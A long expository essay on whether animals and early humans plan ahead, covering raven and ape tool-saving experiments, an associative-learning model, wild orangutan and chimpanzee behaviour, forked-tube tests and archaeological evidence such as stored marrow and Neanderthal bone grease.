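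In the first experiment, the birds saw the baited box, or the person asking for the token, when they had no stone or token to use. An hour later, in a different place, they could take an object from a tray that held the stone or token and three useless objects. The box or the person appeared again 15 minutes later. The second experiment extended this wait to 17 hours. In the third, the wait was again 15 minutes, and the tray also held a piece of food that the ravens could eat at once but that was smaller and less attractive than the food they could get by waiting. The fourth was the same as the third except that the birds could use the object straight away. The table shows how often they took the stone or the token, calculated from the results for each bird.

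| Experiment | Wait before use | Immediate food on the tray | Took the stone | Took the token | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | No | 89% | 99% | 25% |
| 2 | 17 hours | No | 94% | 100% | 25% |
| 3 | 15 minutes | Yes | 74% | 73% | 20% |
| 4 | None | Yes | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The ravens usually used what they had taken. After the 17-hour wait, they chose the stone and then used it in 89 per cent of trials, and did the same with the token in 96 per cent. When the tray held food but no stone or token, they took the food every time, so they were giving up something they liked when they chose the stone or token instead.

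The first experiment had two halves with four birds in each, which gave eight first trials. The ravens chose the right object in all eight and used it later in six. Four of the five birds succeeded in their first test, before they had experienced the delay or its outcome. Kabadayi and Osvath take this as evidence that the birds were not acting from habit. They also point to the rise from about 73 to 100 per cent when the wait was removed. They argue that a bird that saw a token as just a valuable object should take it equally often however long the wait. They conclude that the ravens took account of how far off the reward was, and that planning evolved separately in birds and apes, whose last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago.

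The experimenters in the ape and raven studies did not let the animals have their fill of the reward before choosing. An ape that likes the contents of the apparatus probably liked them just as much an hour earlier. The experiments are therefore closer to the spoon test than to a test of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, and to that extent Zentall goes too far in also counting them as evidence against the hypothesis.

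### The objections to the raven study

When the study came out, the psychologist Jonathan Redshaw told Scientific American that it implied flexible planning may have evolved at least twice. Later that year he, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf published a more sceptical reply. They pointed out that the ravens had learnt, before any test, that the stone and the token led to food and that the other objects did not. A bird that simply preferred objects connected with food would choose correctly on its first trial, without thinking about what would happen 15 minutes later.

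Hampton (2019) wrote more bluntly in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids* that the report "does not demonstrate planning in ravens", and he asked for experiments that explicitly test the alternatives. In his title, he extends the criticism from corvids (the family that includes crows, ravens and jays) to the work on apes.

The claim that ravens had no predisposition for the task is also open to question, because they kept the stones and tokens by hiding them, as they do with food. Valérie Dufour, who had run similar tests with chimpanzees, told Milius, for *Ravens pass tests of planning ahead in unnatural tasks*, that food-storing birds naturally keep track of what they store and where. She still found it remarkable that the ravens could apply these skills to other tasks.

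In their reply, *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*, Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures that the animal cannot currently sense, in areas where it has no predisposition. This standard is lower than the one used here, because an animal could meet it just by learning which objects are worth having.

### How learning could produce the same choices

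Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested the sceptics' explanation by running both studies on simulated animals that learn only by association.

The model treats an experience as a sequence in which the animal perceives a stimulus S, performs a behaviour B and then perceives a new stimulus S′. It gives each animal two kinds of memory. One is *v*(S→B), the value of performing B when S is present. The other is *w*(S), the learnt value of S itself. Some stimuli, such as food, also have an inborn value *u*. After each step the animal updates both memories:

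Δ*v*(S→B) = α × [*u*(S′) + *w*(S′) − *v*(S→B)]

Δ*w*(S) = α × [*u*(S′) + *w*(S′) − *w*(S)]

The symbol Δ means "change in". The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far a value moves after one experience. The model allows a different rate for each memory, but Lind used the same one for both. In each equation, the bracket contains the difference between what the animal got and what it had expected. What it got includes both the inborn and the learnt value of the new stimulus, so a step can count as a success even when it leads only to a stimulus the animal has learnt to value.

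A third equation determines what the animal does. The probability that it performs B when it perceives S is

Pr(S→B) = exp[β*v*(S→B)] / Σ exp[β*v*(S→B′)]

where the sum covers every behaviour B′ available to it. If β is 0, the animal chooses at random. The larger β is, the more reliably it chooses the behaviour with the highest value.

The tube task has two steps. The ape sees the tube and takes it, which leads to the apparatus, and then uses the tube there, which leads to the reward. Suppose the reward has an inborn value of 10, the tube and the apparatus have no inborn value, α is 0.5 and all learnt values start at 0.

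On the first trial, the ape takes the tube and arrives at an apparatus that has a learnt value of 0, so the value of taking the tube stays at 0. It then uses the tube and gets the reward. This raises both the value of using the tube and the learnt value of the apparatus by 0.5 × (10 − 0), from 0 to 5.

On the second trial, taking the tube leads to an apparatus worth 5, so the value of taking the tube rises by 0.5 × (5 − 0) to 2.5. The reward then raises the value of the apparatus to 7.5. On the third trial, the value of taking the tube rises by 0.5 × (7.5 − 2.5) to 5. With further trials it approaches 10, the value of the reward.

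The last column of the next table shows the result of the choice rule, with β set to 1, for an ape choosing between the tube and three objects that each have a value of 0.

| Trials completed | Value of taking the tube | Learnt value of the apparatus | Chance of choosing the tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 25% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 80% |
| 3 | 5 | 8.75 | 98% |

Value has spread backwards from the reward to the apparatus and from the apparatus to the tube, as it spread from the crisps to the bag in the gull's case. Without *w*, the ape would learn to use the tube at the apparatus, but the tube's own value would stay at 0 because taking it would never be followed directly by anything with inborn value. When Lind also ran the simulations without *w*, the simulated animals did not come to prefer the tools, and the simulated ravens increasingly took the small piece of food.

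### Why the wait hardly matters in the model

In Lind's model, the ape can take the tube 14 hours before it is needed without connecting that choice to the later result. The ape learnt the tube's value during training, when the reward came soon after, and it keeps that value in long-term memory. It takes the tube because it values it. When it meets the apparatus the next morning, it uses the tube because doing so there has been rewarded before.

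In the simulation, Lind represented each minute of waiting as one step in which the animal perceives only its surroundings. These steps have little effect on what the animal has learnt. He compares the ravens to a dog that has learnt to put toys in a basket for a treat, and remarks that nobody would expect the dog to forget the trick overnight.

Lind simulated each study with 500 animals, setting the reward value at 6 for the good food and 2 for the small piece, the learning rate at 0.2 and β at 1. Like the real animals, the simulated ones chose the working objects more often than chance. The simulated apes improved during the two experiments with the tube and did worse when the tool changed to a hook. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, just as the real ravens had done better than the real apes. Lind attributes this to the ravens' longer training and their chance to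 learn beforehand that the other objects were useless.

The simulated ravens also showed what looks like self-control, passing up the small piece of food because the token had become worth more to them. Their performance dipped in the third experiment and was almost perfect in the fourth. Kabadayi and Osvath had explained this difference by the birds' sense of time, but Lind points out that in the fourth experiment the ravens could earn a reward after every correct choice, while in the others the choice before the wait earned no immediate reward. The fourth experiment also came last, when the birds had had the most practice.

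However, the simulated ravens took the stone less often than the real ones, perhaps because the real birds had lived among people and objects for years and the simulated ones had no such experience. The worst match was for the experiment in which apes received a reward just for bringing back the hook, where the simulated apes did better than the real ones. Lind suggests that the real apes may not have connected the reward with a tool they had picked up so much earlier, and he doubts that the result means much.

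Lind also simulated only part of the task. He assumed that the animals already knew how to hold objects and move between rooms, and the simulated apes could only take an object, use the tool or do nothing. The model therefore explains why an ape picks up a tube but not why it keeps the tube and brings it back the next morning. A general habit of keeping valued things might explain this, but Lind did not test that.

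He concludes only that nobody can rule out associative learning as a complete explanation of the two studies. He supports this with an analogy to artificial intelligence, where programs that learn in a similar way have beaten people at video games, Go and chess. The analogy is weaker for the board games, where the programs also search through possible future moves before choosing one, which is planning by the definition used here. Their success is therefore not evidence that learnt values alone can substitute for planning.

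The model makes falsifiable predictions. Suppose an ape has used a tube and a hook equally often, each with a different apparatus. The experimenter shows the ape which apparatus will be available later, then takes the ape elsewhere to choose a tool. If the ape values each tool only by its past rewards, it should choose the two equally often, whereas an ape that anticipates the task should choose the tool that fits the apparatus it was shown.

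Another test would be to let an ape that values the tube discover, while it has no tube, that the apparatus no longer works. In the model, this lowers the value of the apparatus, but the value of *taking the tube* does not change until the ape has taken it again and been disappointed. An ape that leaves the tube behind at the next opportunity has combined two things it learnt separately, which Lind says models of this kind cannot do.

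### The best evidence for planning

The strongest evidence for planning comes from cases where an animal's past rewards favour one choice and an object's future use favours another. Mathias and Helena Osvath (2008) looked for such cases in chimpanzees and orangutans that used a hose to drink fruit soup. The apes often chose the hose over a favourite fruit, even though they could not use it until later. When they had just chosen a hose and were offered the same choice again, they tended to take the fruit. If they simply valued hoses more than fruit, they should have taken a second one. In another test, they chose among objects they had never handled and mostly picked those that would work.

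A single fixed value for the hose does not easily explain these results. An associative account still can, with extra assumptions. Already having a hose might be a stimulus that changes what the ape does next, and an unfamiliar tube might gain value because it looks like the familiar one. Suddendorf, Corballis and Emma Collier-Baker disputed the planning interpretation in *How great is great ape foresight?* (2009).

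An experiment by Dufour and Elisabeth Sterck poses the opposite problem. They rewarded chimpanzees many times for handing over a token and confirmed that the animals knew what it was for. When they introduced an hour's delay, the chimpanzees did not collect the token in advance, although the same animals succeeded with tools. Osvath and Persson argue that these chimpanzees should have passed the token test easily if animals simply take whatever has brought them the most reward.

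Osvath and Persson repeated the token experiment with two chimpanzees and two orangutans that were used to exchanging things with people. After 5 to 14 training trials, the animals could select a metal strip and exchange it later. One orangutan did most of his trials after a two-year break, without retraining. This shows that apes can do the task, but it makes the failure of Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees harder to interpret. Those chimpanzees may have valued the token only when a person was there asking for it, which an associative model could explain.

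Capuchins and Tonkean macaques did not pass the delayed exchange, and long-tailed macaques saved tools for later only after extensive training. Monkeys also learn by association, so an associative explanation of the apes' success has to explain why monkeys did worse. Lind's general view is that such differences between species may come from curiosity, attention, motivation and the range of things an animal tends to do. That is possible, but his simulations of apes and ravens did not test it.

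*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Markus Boeckle, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment that comes closest to the test with two tools. Taylor and Suddendorf, who had criticised the raven study, were among the co-authors. The crows saw a baited apparatus, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. They chose the tool that fitted the apparatus they had seen over tools that had been useful before and a less valued piece of food.

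A fixed value for each tool cannot explain the crows' choices, because the right tool depended on which apparatus the crow had seen. The sight of the apparatus could still have acted as a learnt cue for the matching tool, since the crows had already learnt the order of events. But the cue would have had to work after five minutes, and on Lind and Jon-And's account an animal's memory of what it has just seen might not last that long. Field studies of wild apes avoid the objection about training, because nobody has taught the apes what to do, but these studies lack the experimental control that makes the crow result informative.

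## How far ahead animals plan, and for how many possible outcomes

Observers can usually tell what a wild ape intends only once it acts, but male orangutans call in one direction before they travel. Fully mature males, which have wide cheek pads, give "long calls" about four times a day, and these carry more than a kilometre. A male faces the same way throughout a call, which lasts 80 seconds on average. Van Schaik and colleagues tested whether this direction predicts where he will go.

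They analysed 1,169 calls from 15 males at Suaq Balimbing, a swamp forest in Sumatra. Observers took a compass bearing for each call and mapped the male's position every half hour. The researchers measured the angle between the direction of the call and the direction from the calling place to the male's later positions. This angle can be anything from 0 to 180 degrees, so it would average about 90 if calls and travel were unrelated. After the first call of the day not provoked by a disturbance, the median angle was 45 degrees an hour later and 62 degrees six hours later. It stayed significantly below 90 for eight hours.

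The evening calls are more relevant to planning. Males gave 41 unprovoked calls shortly before settling in their nests for the night, and the direction of these calls predicted their direction of travel better than chance until four o'clock the next afternoon, about 22 hours later. The median difference between the two directions was mostly 50 to 63 degrees, so the prediction was loose, but it was about as good in the afternoon as in the morning.

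To test whether a male simply keeps going the way he was already heading, the researchers looked at 18 evenings when the call pointed more than 45 degrees away from his last hour of travel. At seven the next morning, his position was no closer to the called direction than expected by chance, but between noon and three it was significantly closer. The researchers attribute the delay to detours for food. He also can't be following a fixed inherited bearing, as a young warbler does, because his direction changes from day to day.

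Another simple explanation, which fits better, is that in the evening a male already wants to reach a particular place, such as a fruiting tree, and still wants to when he wakes. This would require memory and a lasting desire, but not imagining the next day or comparing destinations. Van Schaik and colleagues prefer to call the behaviour planning, though they accept that a field study cannot identify the mechanism. Their data are also uneven, since one dominant male gave 30 of the 41 evening calls. But even if the simple explanation is right, the males keep the same aim overnight and through their morning detours, which is coherence on the scale of a day.

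### Chimpanzees on the way to food

Karline Janmaat and colleagues followed five wild female chimpanzees for 275 days, recording where they slept, when they left their nests and where they ate breakfast. The females were more likely to nest on the way to their breakfast tree if it was a fig tree, whose fruit is available for a shorter time than other fruit. They also set out earlier for figs, but only when the trees were far away, as Janmaat explains in *What animals do not do or fail to find*. They reached distant fig trees at about the same time of day as nearby ones, so she concluded that they left early to allow for the longer journey.

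Thom and Clayton (2015) pointed out in a commentary, *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, that the females could have learnt to do this over many years. Janmaat's team counted only the first visit to each breakfast tree, which rules out learning from repeated visits during the study but not from visits before it. A chimpanzee that has often arrived late at distant fig trees and found little fruit might learn to leave earlier when she has far to go. This explains the early departures fairly well. It would explain the nests only if she also had a habit of moving towards good food before dark, which is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

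Thom and Clayton suggested briefly delaying a chimpanzee to see whether she changes course for a tree that is less likely to be empty when she arrives. They would count truly flexible route planning as strong evidence of some kind of thinking about the future, but they doubt it would refute the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because a chimpanzee on her way to breakfast probably already wants food.

Chimpanzees also carry tools to their food. In the Goualougo Triangle, a forest in the Republic of Congo, they fish for termites with probes made from herb stems. To reach an underground nest, they first have to push a tunnel through the soil with a strong stick. Musgrave, Koni and colleagues (2023), in *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, studied about 25 hours of video from cameras at termite nests, covering a year of visits. The chimpanzees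 had brought 190 of the 239 probes, but only 8 of the 42 sticks. This is efficient because probes wear out quickly, while the sticks that chimpanzees leave at the nests last for weeks or months. A chimpanzee arrived at an underground nest with both tools seven times. None brought a stick to a nest above ground, where it is not needed.

The simplest explanation is that a chimpanzee sees a nest, or recognises the area around it, and picks a stem because doing so has led to termites before. This explanation fits most of the visits. Suitable herbs grew within 20 metres of 33 of the 37 nests surveyed, and the cameras often failed to show whether the chimpanzee could already see the nest when it picked the stem. The explanation works less well for the few recordings in which the nest was out of sight, because the chimpanzee probably had to remember what kind of nest it was going to. Musgrave and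 colleagues classify the behaviour as at least planning for a current need. The chimpanzee probably uses the stem within minutes of picking it.

### Santino's stones

Santino, a male chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden, gathered stones before the zoo opened and threw them at visitors later in the day. He also collected pieces of concrete to throw. Mathias Osvath, who described the behaviour in 2009, stressed that Santino was calm while gathering the stones and agitated while throwing them. His agitation therefore could not explain why he had collected them.

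However, associative learning could explain why Santino gathered stones. If he found it rewarding to make visitors back away, having stones within reach would gain value, and then so would gathering them, just as value spreads from the apparatus to the tube in Lind's model. Nobody seems to have recorded how the habit began, so this explanation fits the gathering well.

His later behaviour is harder to explain. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* (Osvath and Karvonen, 2012) reports that he began hiding stones from visitors under hay and behind other objects. He was never observed hiding stones while he could see people. When he threw the hidden stones, he skipped his usual threatening display, so visitors had no warning. As far as the researchers could establish, he had never used hay in this way before.

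If Santino put down the first heap of hay to hide stones, past rewards for hiding them cannot explain why he did it. He might instead have moved the hay for some other reason, left stones under it by chance, and repeated this because visitors then stayed within range. This explanation seems strained, but a few observations of one animal cannot rule it out.

At four of 34 research sites, wild chimpanzees have also built up piles of stones at the foot of certain trees. *Chimpanzee accumulative stone throwing* describes 64 filmed events in which chimpanzees threw stones at such trees or banged stones against the trunk. These piles can grow just because the stones stay where they land, so a pile alone is not evidence of planning. The evidence that Santino planned is stronger because he put his stones in place hours before he threw them.

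### The forked tube

In all these cases, the animal prepared for one outcome. People often prepare for several, as when someone packs for both sun and rain. In 2016 Redshaw and Suddendorf introduced a simple test of this ability. An experimenter drops a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and it falls out of one of the two lower ends. The participant cannot know which, so the only way to be sure of catching the reward is to hold a hand under each.

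The test needs no language, and the tube is in front of the participant throughout. *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare* (2018) adds that using a second hand takes almost no effort and each outcome is equally likely, so participants who fail are unlikely to have decided that one outcome wasn't worth preparing for.

Four-year-old children typically covered both exits on the first trial and continued to do so. Two-year-olds rarely did so at first, and none of the three chimpanzees and five orangutans did. *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* (Redshaw and Suddendorf, 2024) combined this experiment with two later ones. Five of the 14 apes and monkeys covered both exits at some point without having seen anyone do it, but all five went back to covering one. An animal that understands that covering both exits guarantees success has no reason to stop,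 but one that finds the method by chance may well drop it, because covering one exit also works half the time.

Apes might also find it difficult to cover two exits at once. Megan Lambert and Osvath gave chimpanzees two parallel tubes. The chimpanzees covered both exits on 24.4 per cent of trials when food fell from both tubes at once, and on 3.4 per cent when it fell from one tube they could not predict. Lambert and Osvath concluded that covering two exits is hard for chimpanzees in general. Redshaw and Suddendorf replied that physical difficulty cannot explain why the chimpanzees did it seven times as often when both tubes delivered food. It seems that chimpanzees do find the movement hard, and that uncertainty made them even less likely to use it.

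Jan Engelmann and colleagues tried to avoid this difficulty by training chimpanzees to steady two platforms, each holding food. A stone then fell through a tube onto one of the platforms and knocked the food off unless the chimpanzee was steadying that platform. When the tube was forked, the stone could hit either platform, and the chimpanzees steadied both on 72 per cent of trials. When the tube was straight, the stone could hit only one, but they still steadied both on 49 per cent. On the first trial the difference was negligible, with eight of 16 chimpanzees steadying both platforms under the forked tube and seven under the straight one.

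Redshaw and Suddendorf suggested that the second exit might simply have drawn attention to the second piece of food. A chimpanzee that wants both pieces can hold both platforms without understanding that the stone will hit only one of them. Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*, agreed that no single straightforward test can settle whether chimpanzees represent alternative possibilities.

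### Elephants, and chimpanzees again

Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025), in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, tested 12 elephants in Thailand with the forked tube. An elephant can cover both exits by putting the tip of its trunk under one and curving the rest under the other. Most of the elephants had 180 trials alone and 180 with a partner. Eight covered both exits at least once, but only a 16-year-old female called Nammei did so regularly. She first did it after 205 trials. In her 192 trials alone from then on, she covered both exits 89 times and got the food 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from covering one exit.

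The researchers think that Nammei most likely learnt this by trial and error. They are cautious about interpreting the other elephants' failure, because the movement was awkward and the extra reward was small. Even Nammei caught fewer than half of the pieces that fell towards the curve of her trunk. Perfect performance would have earned an elephant about six more bits of apple in every 12 trials, and elephants can need up to 250 kilograms of food a day.

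Such failures can be misleading. *Why might animals remember?* (Boyle and Brown, 2024) describes a well-known case with gibbons, whose hands are badly shaped for lifting things off the ground. They did worse than other apes when they had to pick up a stick to pull food towards them, which suggested that they did not understand the problem, but they did as well as other apes when the objects were at shoulder height.

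The newest experiment suggests that the early tests also underestimated chimpanzees. In *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities*, Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026) tested 24 adults at a sanctuary in Uganda, using an upside-down U-shaped tube with its ends 60 centimetres apart. The chimpanzees had first practised catching food from a single straight tube, which taught them how to catch it but not to cover two ends. More than half covered both ends on their own at some point, which the researchers had not expected.

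First trials are more informative, because the animals cannot yet have learnt from the test. Hope and colleagues, citing these results before publication, report that four of 21 chimpanzees covered both ends on their first trial, and that three did so on 18 trials in a row. Those three did about as well as four-year-old children, but they may not have thought about where the food could fall. The straight tube had taught them to put a hand under a tube's end, so when they saw two ends they might simply have put a hand under each. Redshaw and Suddendorf accept that some children may pass this way too. One could test this by showing the chimpanzees that one side is blocked. If they still cover both ends, they are probably just putting a hand under every end they see.

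Warren and colleagues had also wondered whether two chimpanzees would share the task, with each covering one end. Wild chimpanzees seem to do something similar when they hunt monkeys, blocking different escape routes so that each hunter needs to anticipate only one. Pairs in the experiment shared the tube this way in only 12 of 684 trials, according to Hope and colleagues. Individuals used both hands more often with a partner present than when alone, perhaps because they were competing for the food.

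### Human uniqueness or continuity

In *The Invention of Tomorrow* (2022), Suddendorf, Redshaw and Adam Bulley say they think the main difference between humans and other animals is the ability to compare alternative futures. On this view, people imagine several ways events could go, recognise them as alternatives, and choose or prepare accordingly. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Do animals contemplate their future?*, the neuroscientist Sen Cheng, who worked on the question with Suddendorf, says there is no evidence that animals construct and compare future scenarios as humans do. In an experiment that fits this view, apes could make tools for a later task. They needed at least eight but made fewer than two on average.

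Redshaw and Suddendorf suggest that an animal may represent "maybe left" and "maybe right" without understanding that it must be one or the other. They do not claim that apes are unable to represent alternatives, and they cite recordings from the rodent hippocampus in which activity switches between two possible futures in less than a second.

Clayton and Osvath defend continuity between humans and other animals, arguing that foresight draws on abilities, such as memory for events and spatial imagination, that other species share to varying degrees. Thom and Clayton therefore expect any pass-or-fail test to be of limited use. They add that even people are not very good at separating present from future needs. For example, people buy too much when they shop hungry. *Measuring episodic memory and mental time travel* (Collaro, Barton and colleagues, 2024) argues that evolution modifies existing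 structures, so it would be very surprising if such an important human ability had no basis in other species.

The evolutionary argument shows that foresight must have had precursors, but not that living apes have much of it. The species between humans and their last common ancestor with chimpanzees are extinct, so a large gap between humans and living apes could remain even if foresight evolved gradually. The argument for human uniqueness depends heavily on failed tests, and the 2026 experiment shows how much such failures can depend on the apparatus. In *It is about time*, Martin-Ordas (2020) takes a position between the two and suggests that many species may share a basic understanding of time, while language and culture shape how humans think about past and future events. This seems plausible, but it leaves open how far ahead an ape can think without language and culture.

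The forked tube also tests only whether an animal prepares for two outcomes it does not control. This is narrower than planning as defined here, which requires the animal to compare the results of its own actions. An ape might fail with the tube and still choose between two fig trees by imagining the journey to each. Preparing for several outcomes matters more in long projects, because more can go wrong in a month than in five seconds.

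### Which animals plan, and how far ahead

For each species, the table gives the longest planning interval for which researchers have offered evidence, including evidence from experiments with birds and captive apes.

| Species | Longest interval | Type of evidence | Associative explanation excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | Seconds | Brain activity that runs ahead of the animal in a maze | No; it may reflect memories of earlier runs |
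| Asian elephant | About 5 seconds | Forked tube | No; one animal probably learnt by trial and error |
| New Caledonian crow | 10 minutes | Choosing the tool that fits an apparatus seen earlier | Partly; a fixed value for each tool cannot explain it, but a learnt cue might |
| Western scrub-jay | Overnight | Storing food where breakfast will be missing | Not fully; a tendency to spread food around also fits |
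| Bonobo | 14 hours | Saving a tool | No |
| Raven | 17 hours | Saving a stone or token | No |
| Chimpanzee | Overnight | Nesting on the way to figs | No; years of earlier learning could explain it |
| Orangutan | About 22 hours | Evening calls that predict the next day's travel | No; a lasting desire to reach a place could explain it |

Great apes and New Caledonian crows are the animals most likely to plan intentionally. The best evidence for apes is still the Osvaths' hose experiments, which covered about an hour, much less than the longest intervals in the table. Rats also choose actions by their outcomes, at least one step ahead. The evidence for ravens and jays is weaker.

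None of these studies shows an individual animal choosing a plan that spans weeks or months. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle reuse sticks that have lain at a nest for weeks, and females return to particular beehives after years, but memory is enough to explain both. Researchers could also easily have missed such a plan. The observers at Suaq Balimbing followed each orangutan for at most ten days at a time, so they could not have detected a plan that took a month to carry out.

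The claim in the discussion under Ngo's post that animals normally needed to plan far ahead therefore has little support. Many animals need to *act* months before they benefit, but inherited responses and memory seem to be enough for that. If the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees planned no further ahead than living apes appear to, planning months ahead arose within the last several million years, through natural selection, culture or both.

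## What early humans had to plan for

One reply in Ngo's thread said that people had to plan many months ahead to choose where to live, where to hunt and how to raise their children. If that is right, long-range planning probably arose after the human and chimpanzee lines split, because living apes have not been shown to plan beyond the next day. Archaeologists look for signs of such planning in what early humans left behind, and anthropologists have lived with foragers and recorded how far ahead they prepare.

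### How archaeologists measure planning

The archaeologist Lewis Binford used the term "planning depth" for the time between a preparatory action and the action it makes possible. He also considered how much effort people put into preparation and how many of their activities depended on it. As Wenban-Smith explains, Binford thought modern humans plan for the long term, look after their tools and organise their movements across a landscape, while other hominins (species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees) may have lived in a more limited way.

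Roebroeks, Kolen and Rensink challenged this view for the Neanderthal period in *Planning depth, anticipation and the organization of middle palaeolithic technology* (1988). Neanderthals sometimes moved stone more than 100 kilometres, although most of the stone at their western European sites comes from within six kilometres.

Archaeologists estimate planning depth by looking for evidence that preparation and use happened at different times, such as a stone found far from its source or cut marks showing that the skin on a bone had dried before someone removed it. They can then work out the shortest time that could have passed. A stone found 13 kilometres from its source implies a walk of at least about three hours, though its owner might have carried it for a month.

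Planning depth is the time between two actions, whether or not the individual foresaw the second when doing the first. A squirrel that buries a nut in October and eats it in February therefore has a planning depth of four months. Researchers can test a squirrel's foresight by changing its circumstances, but they can't run such experiments on early human toolmakers.

Most sites also combine the remains of many visits. Musgrave and colleagues note that this makes it harder to infer planning from early toolmakers' apparent preference for certain kinds of stone. In a review of early living spaces, Clark and colleagues (2022) point out that patterns in such mixed deposits reflect habitual actions. An individual's months-long project could easily be invisible in these deposits.

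### Stones carried to Nyayanga

*Selective use of distant stone resources by the earliest Oldowan toolmakers* (Finestone, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) describes 401 stone artefacts from Nyayanga, a site in Kenya between 3.04 and 2.58 million years old. About 70 per cent of the artefacts are made of rock that was not readily available nearby. The most common material is quartzite, but the researchers found no suitable quartzite cobble among 2,274 stones from gravels on the surrounding peninsula. The chemistry of the quartzite tools most closely matches that of stones from a river gravel 13 kilometres to the east.

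Chimpanzees can move a stone more than two kilometres in many short trips, without intending to take it that far. If hominins had moved the Nyayanga stones like this, they would have used the quartzite along the way, and it should be in small, heavily flaked pieces. But quartzite makes up 53 per cent of the assemblage's weight, and the cores of distant rock are no more heavily flaked than the local ones. Finestone and colleagues conclude that the toolmakers carried cobbles to the site and did most of the flaking there, possibly because they expected to need tools for processing food.

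*Modeling a primate technological niche*, a simulation study, offers the main alternative. It found that repeated short trips can spread tools over long distances under certain conditions, and it tentatively suggests that hundreds or thousands of years of such trips might explain the patterns at early sites. This mechanism works best where resources are abundant, and it does not easily explain the large, lightly worked cobbles at Nyayanga.

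A deliberate journey therefore seems more likely, although the exact source and the identity of the toolmakers remain unknown. But the journey may have taken only an afternoon, and a toolmaker who had learnt to value quartzite might have picked it up without picturing a particular meal, much as Lind's simulated ravens took stones they had learnt to value. Still, researchers have not seen any other primate carry a heavy stone for hours.

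### Hand-axes and stored marrow

From about 1.8 million years ago, hominins made hand-axes, large stone tools with two worked faces that are typical of the Acheulean tradition. According to Undark's review of *The Invention of Tomorrow*, Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley argue that these tools required more foresight than any other animal could manage. They add that people seem to have carried hand-axes long distances and reused them.

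A skilled modern knapper can make a hand-axe in less than an hour. Some blows only prepare the edge for later ones, so the maker needs either an idea of the finished tool or a well-practised routine. At Boxgrove in England, about 480,000 years ago, people made hand-axes beside a horse they were butchering, which required planning for that immediate task. People carried other hand-axes further, but they could have kept a useful tool without planning a particular future use for it.

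The earliest evidence that people may have kept food for weeks comes from Qesem Cave in Israel. Blasco, Rosell and colleagues (2019) studied animal bones from deposits there that are 420,000 to 200,000 years old. In *Bone marrow storage and delayed consumption at Middle Pleistocene Qesem Cave, Israel*, they propose that people kept the lower leg bones of deer with the skin still on and ate the marrow later.

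*A pantry from 400,000 years ago*, an account from Blasco's research institute, CENIEH, describes how the team tested this. They left 79 leg bones exposed for up to nine weeks, in autumn, in spring and in a chamber that reproduced Israel's climate. Removing the dried skin left distinctive marks, which the team also found on bones from the cave. The marrow fat broke down slowly until about the sixth week, then faster.

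Science Focus' *Ancient humans stored bone marrow in earliest example of preserved food* reports evidence that people saved bones to eat the marrow later, but no one knows how long the bones lay in the cave. The article's figure of up to nine weeks is the length of an experiment. In that experiment, the distinctive marks were most common when the skin had been left on the bones for at least two weeks, so two weeks is a better estimate of the shortest delay.

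People could also have left the bones for two weeks without planning to. After a good hunt, they might have eaten the meat, dropped the legs in a corner and returned to them when they got hungry. The large share of marrow-rich bones does not rule this out, because people may have chosen the parts most worth carrying. *Using Bones to Shape Stones* describes how people at Qesem butchered carcasses elsewhere and brought back only some parts.

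### Glue and shellfish

Neanderthals in Italy were attaching stone tools to handles with birch tar by about 200,000 years ago. In 2019, Patrick Schmidt and colleagues showed that this tar collects on stones beside burning birch bark, so making it doesn't require the carefully controlled process researchers had assumed. But they later argued that tar from Königsaue in Germany came from a more elaborate underground method. At Sibudu in South Africa, about 70,000 years ago, people mixed plant gum with ochre. When Lyn Wadley and colleagues made similar glue, they had to keep adjusting the mixture and its distance from the fire.

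Making such tools requires several materials, none of which would do the job alone, and a series of steps in the right order. This is better evidence of planning than carrying a stone, but the work takes only hours or perhaps a day. People could also have learnt the recipe from others without working out why each step was necessary.

The last-grown edge of a shell can indicate the time of year when someone collected the shellfish, because the oxygen in the shell varies with the temperature of the water. People were eating shellfish at Pinnacle Point in South Africa by about 164,000 years ago. Curtis Marean has argued that people who lived a few kilometres inland would have timed their visits for the lowest tides, which come about every two weeks. To do so, they might have tracked the phases of the moon, but people already camping near the shore could have just seen that the water was low.

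Evidence of seasonal visits can also be misleading. John Parkington inferred from animal remains at much later sites in the Western Cape that people spent winter on the coast and summer inland. Judith Sealy and Nikolaas van der Merwe then measured carbon isotopes in human skeletons and found that many people buried near the coast had eaten so much seafood that they probably lived there all year.

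### Neanderthals and winter food

*Large-scale processing of within-bone nutrients by Neanderthals, 125,000 years ago* (Kindler, Gaudzinski-Windheuser and colleagues, 2025) describes a lakeside site at Neumark-Nord in Germany where Neanderthals brought parts of at least 172 large mammals and smashed the bones. Excavators recovered 118,774 animal remains, most of them from an area of about 50 square metres.

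Recent foragers break up bones like this to make grease. They boil the fragments for hours, let the water cool and skim off the fat. Foragers who live mostly on meat need this fat because the body can safely use only about 300 grams of protein a day, which supplies about 1,200 kilocalories. At Neumark-Nord, the excavators found charcoal and heated stones among the bones but no direct evidence of boiling.

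To make grease, the Neanderthals had to gather bones, fuel and water in one place, and they would have waited hours for the food. That is reasonable evidence for planning within a day. Kindler and colleagues also suggest a much longer plan, in which hunters stored surplus carcass parts around the lakes and later emptied the stores in one or a few trips. This would explain why bones from several species ended up in such a small area with almost no carnivore tooth marks, but the researchers call it speculation. LEIZA's *Neanderthals Ran “Fat Factories” 125,000 Years Ago* (2025), a press release from the institute of several team members, states more confidently that the findings show Neanderthals could plan ahead.

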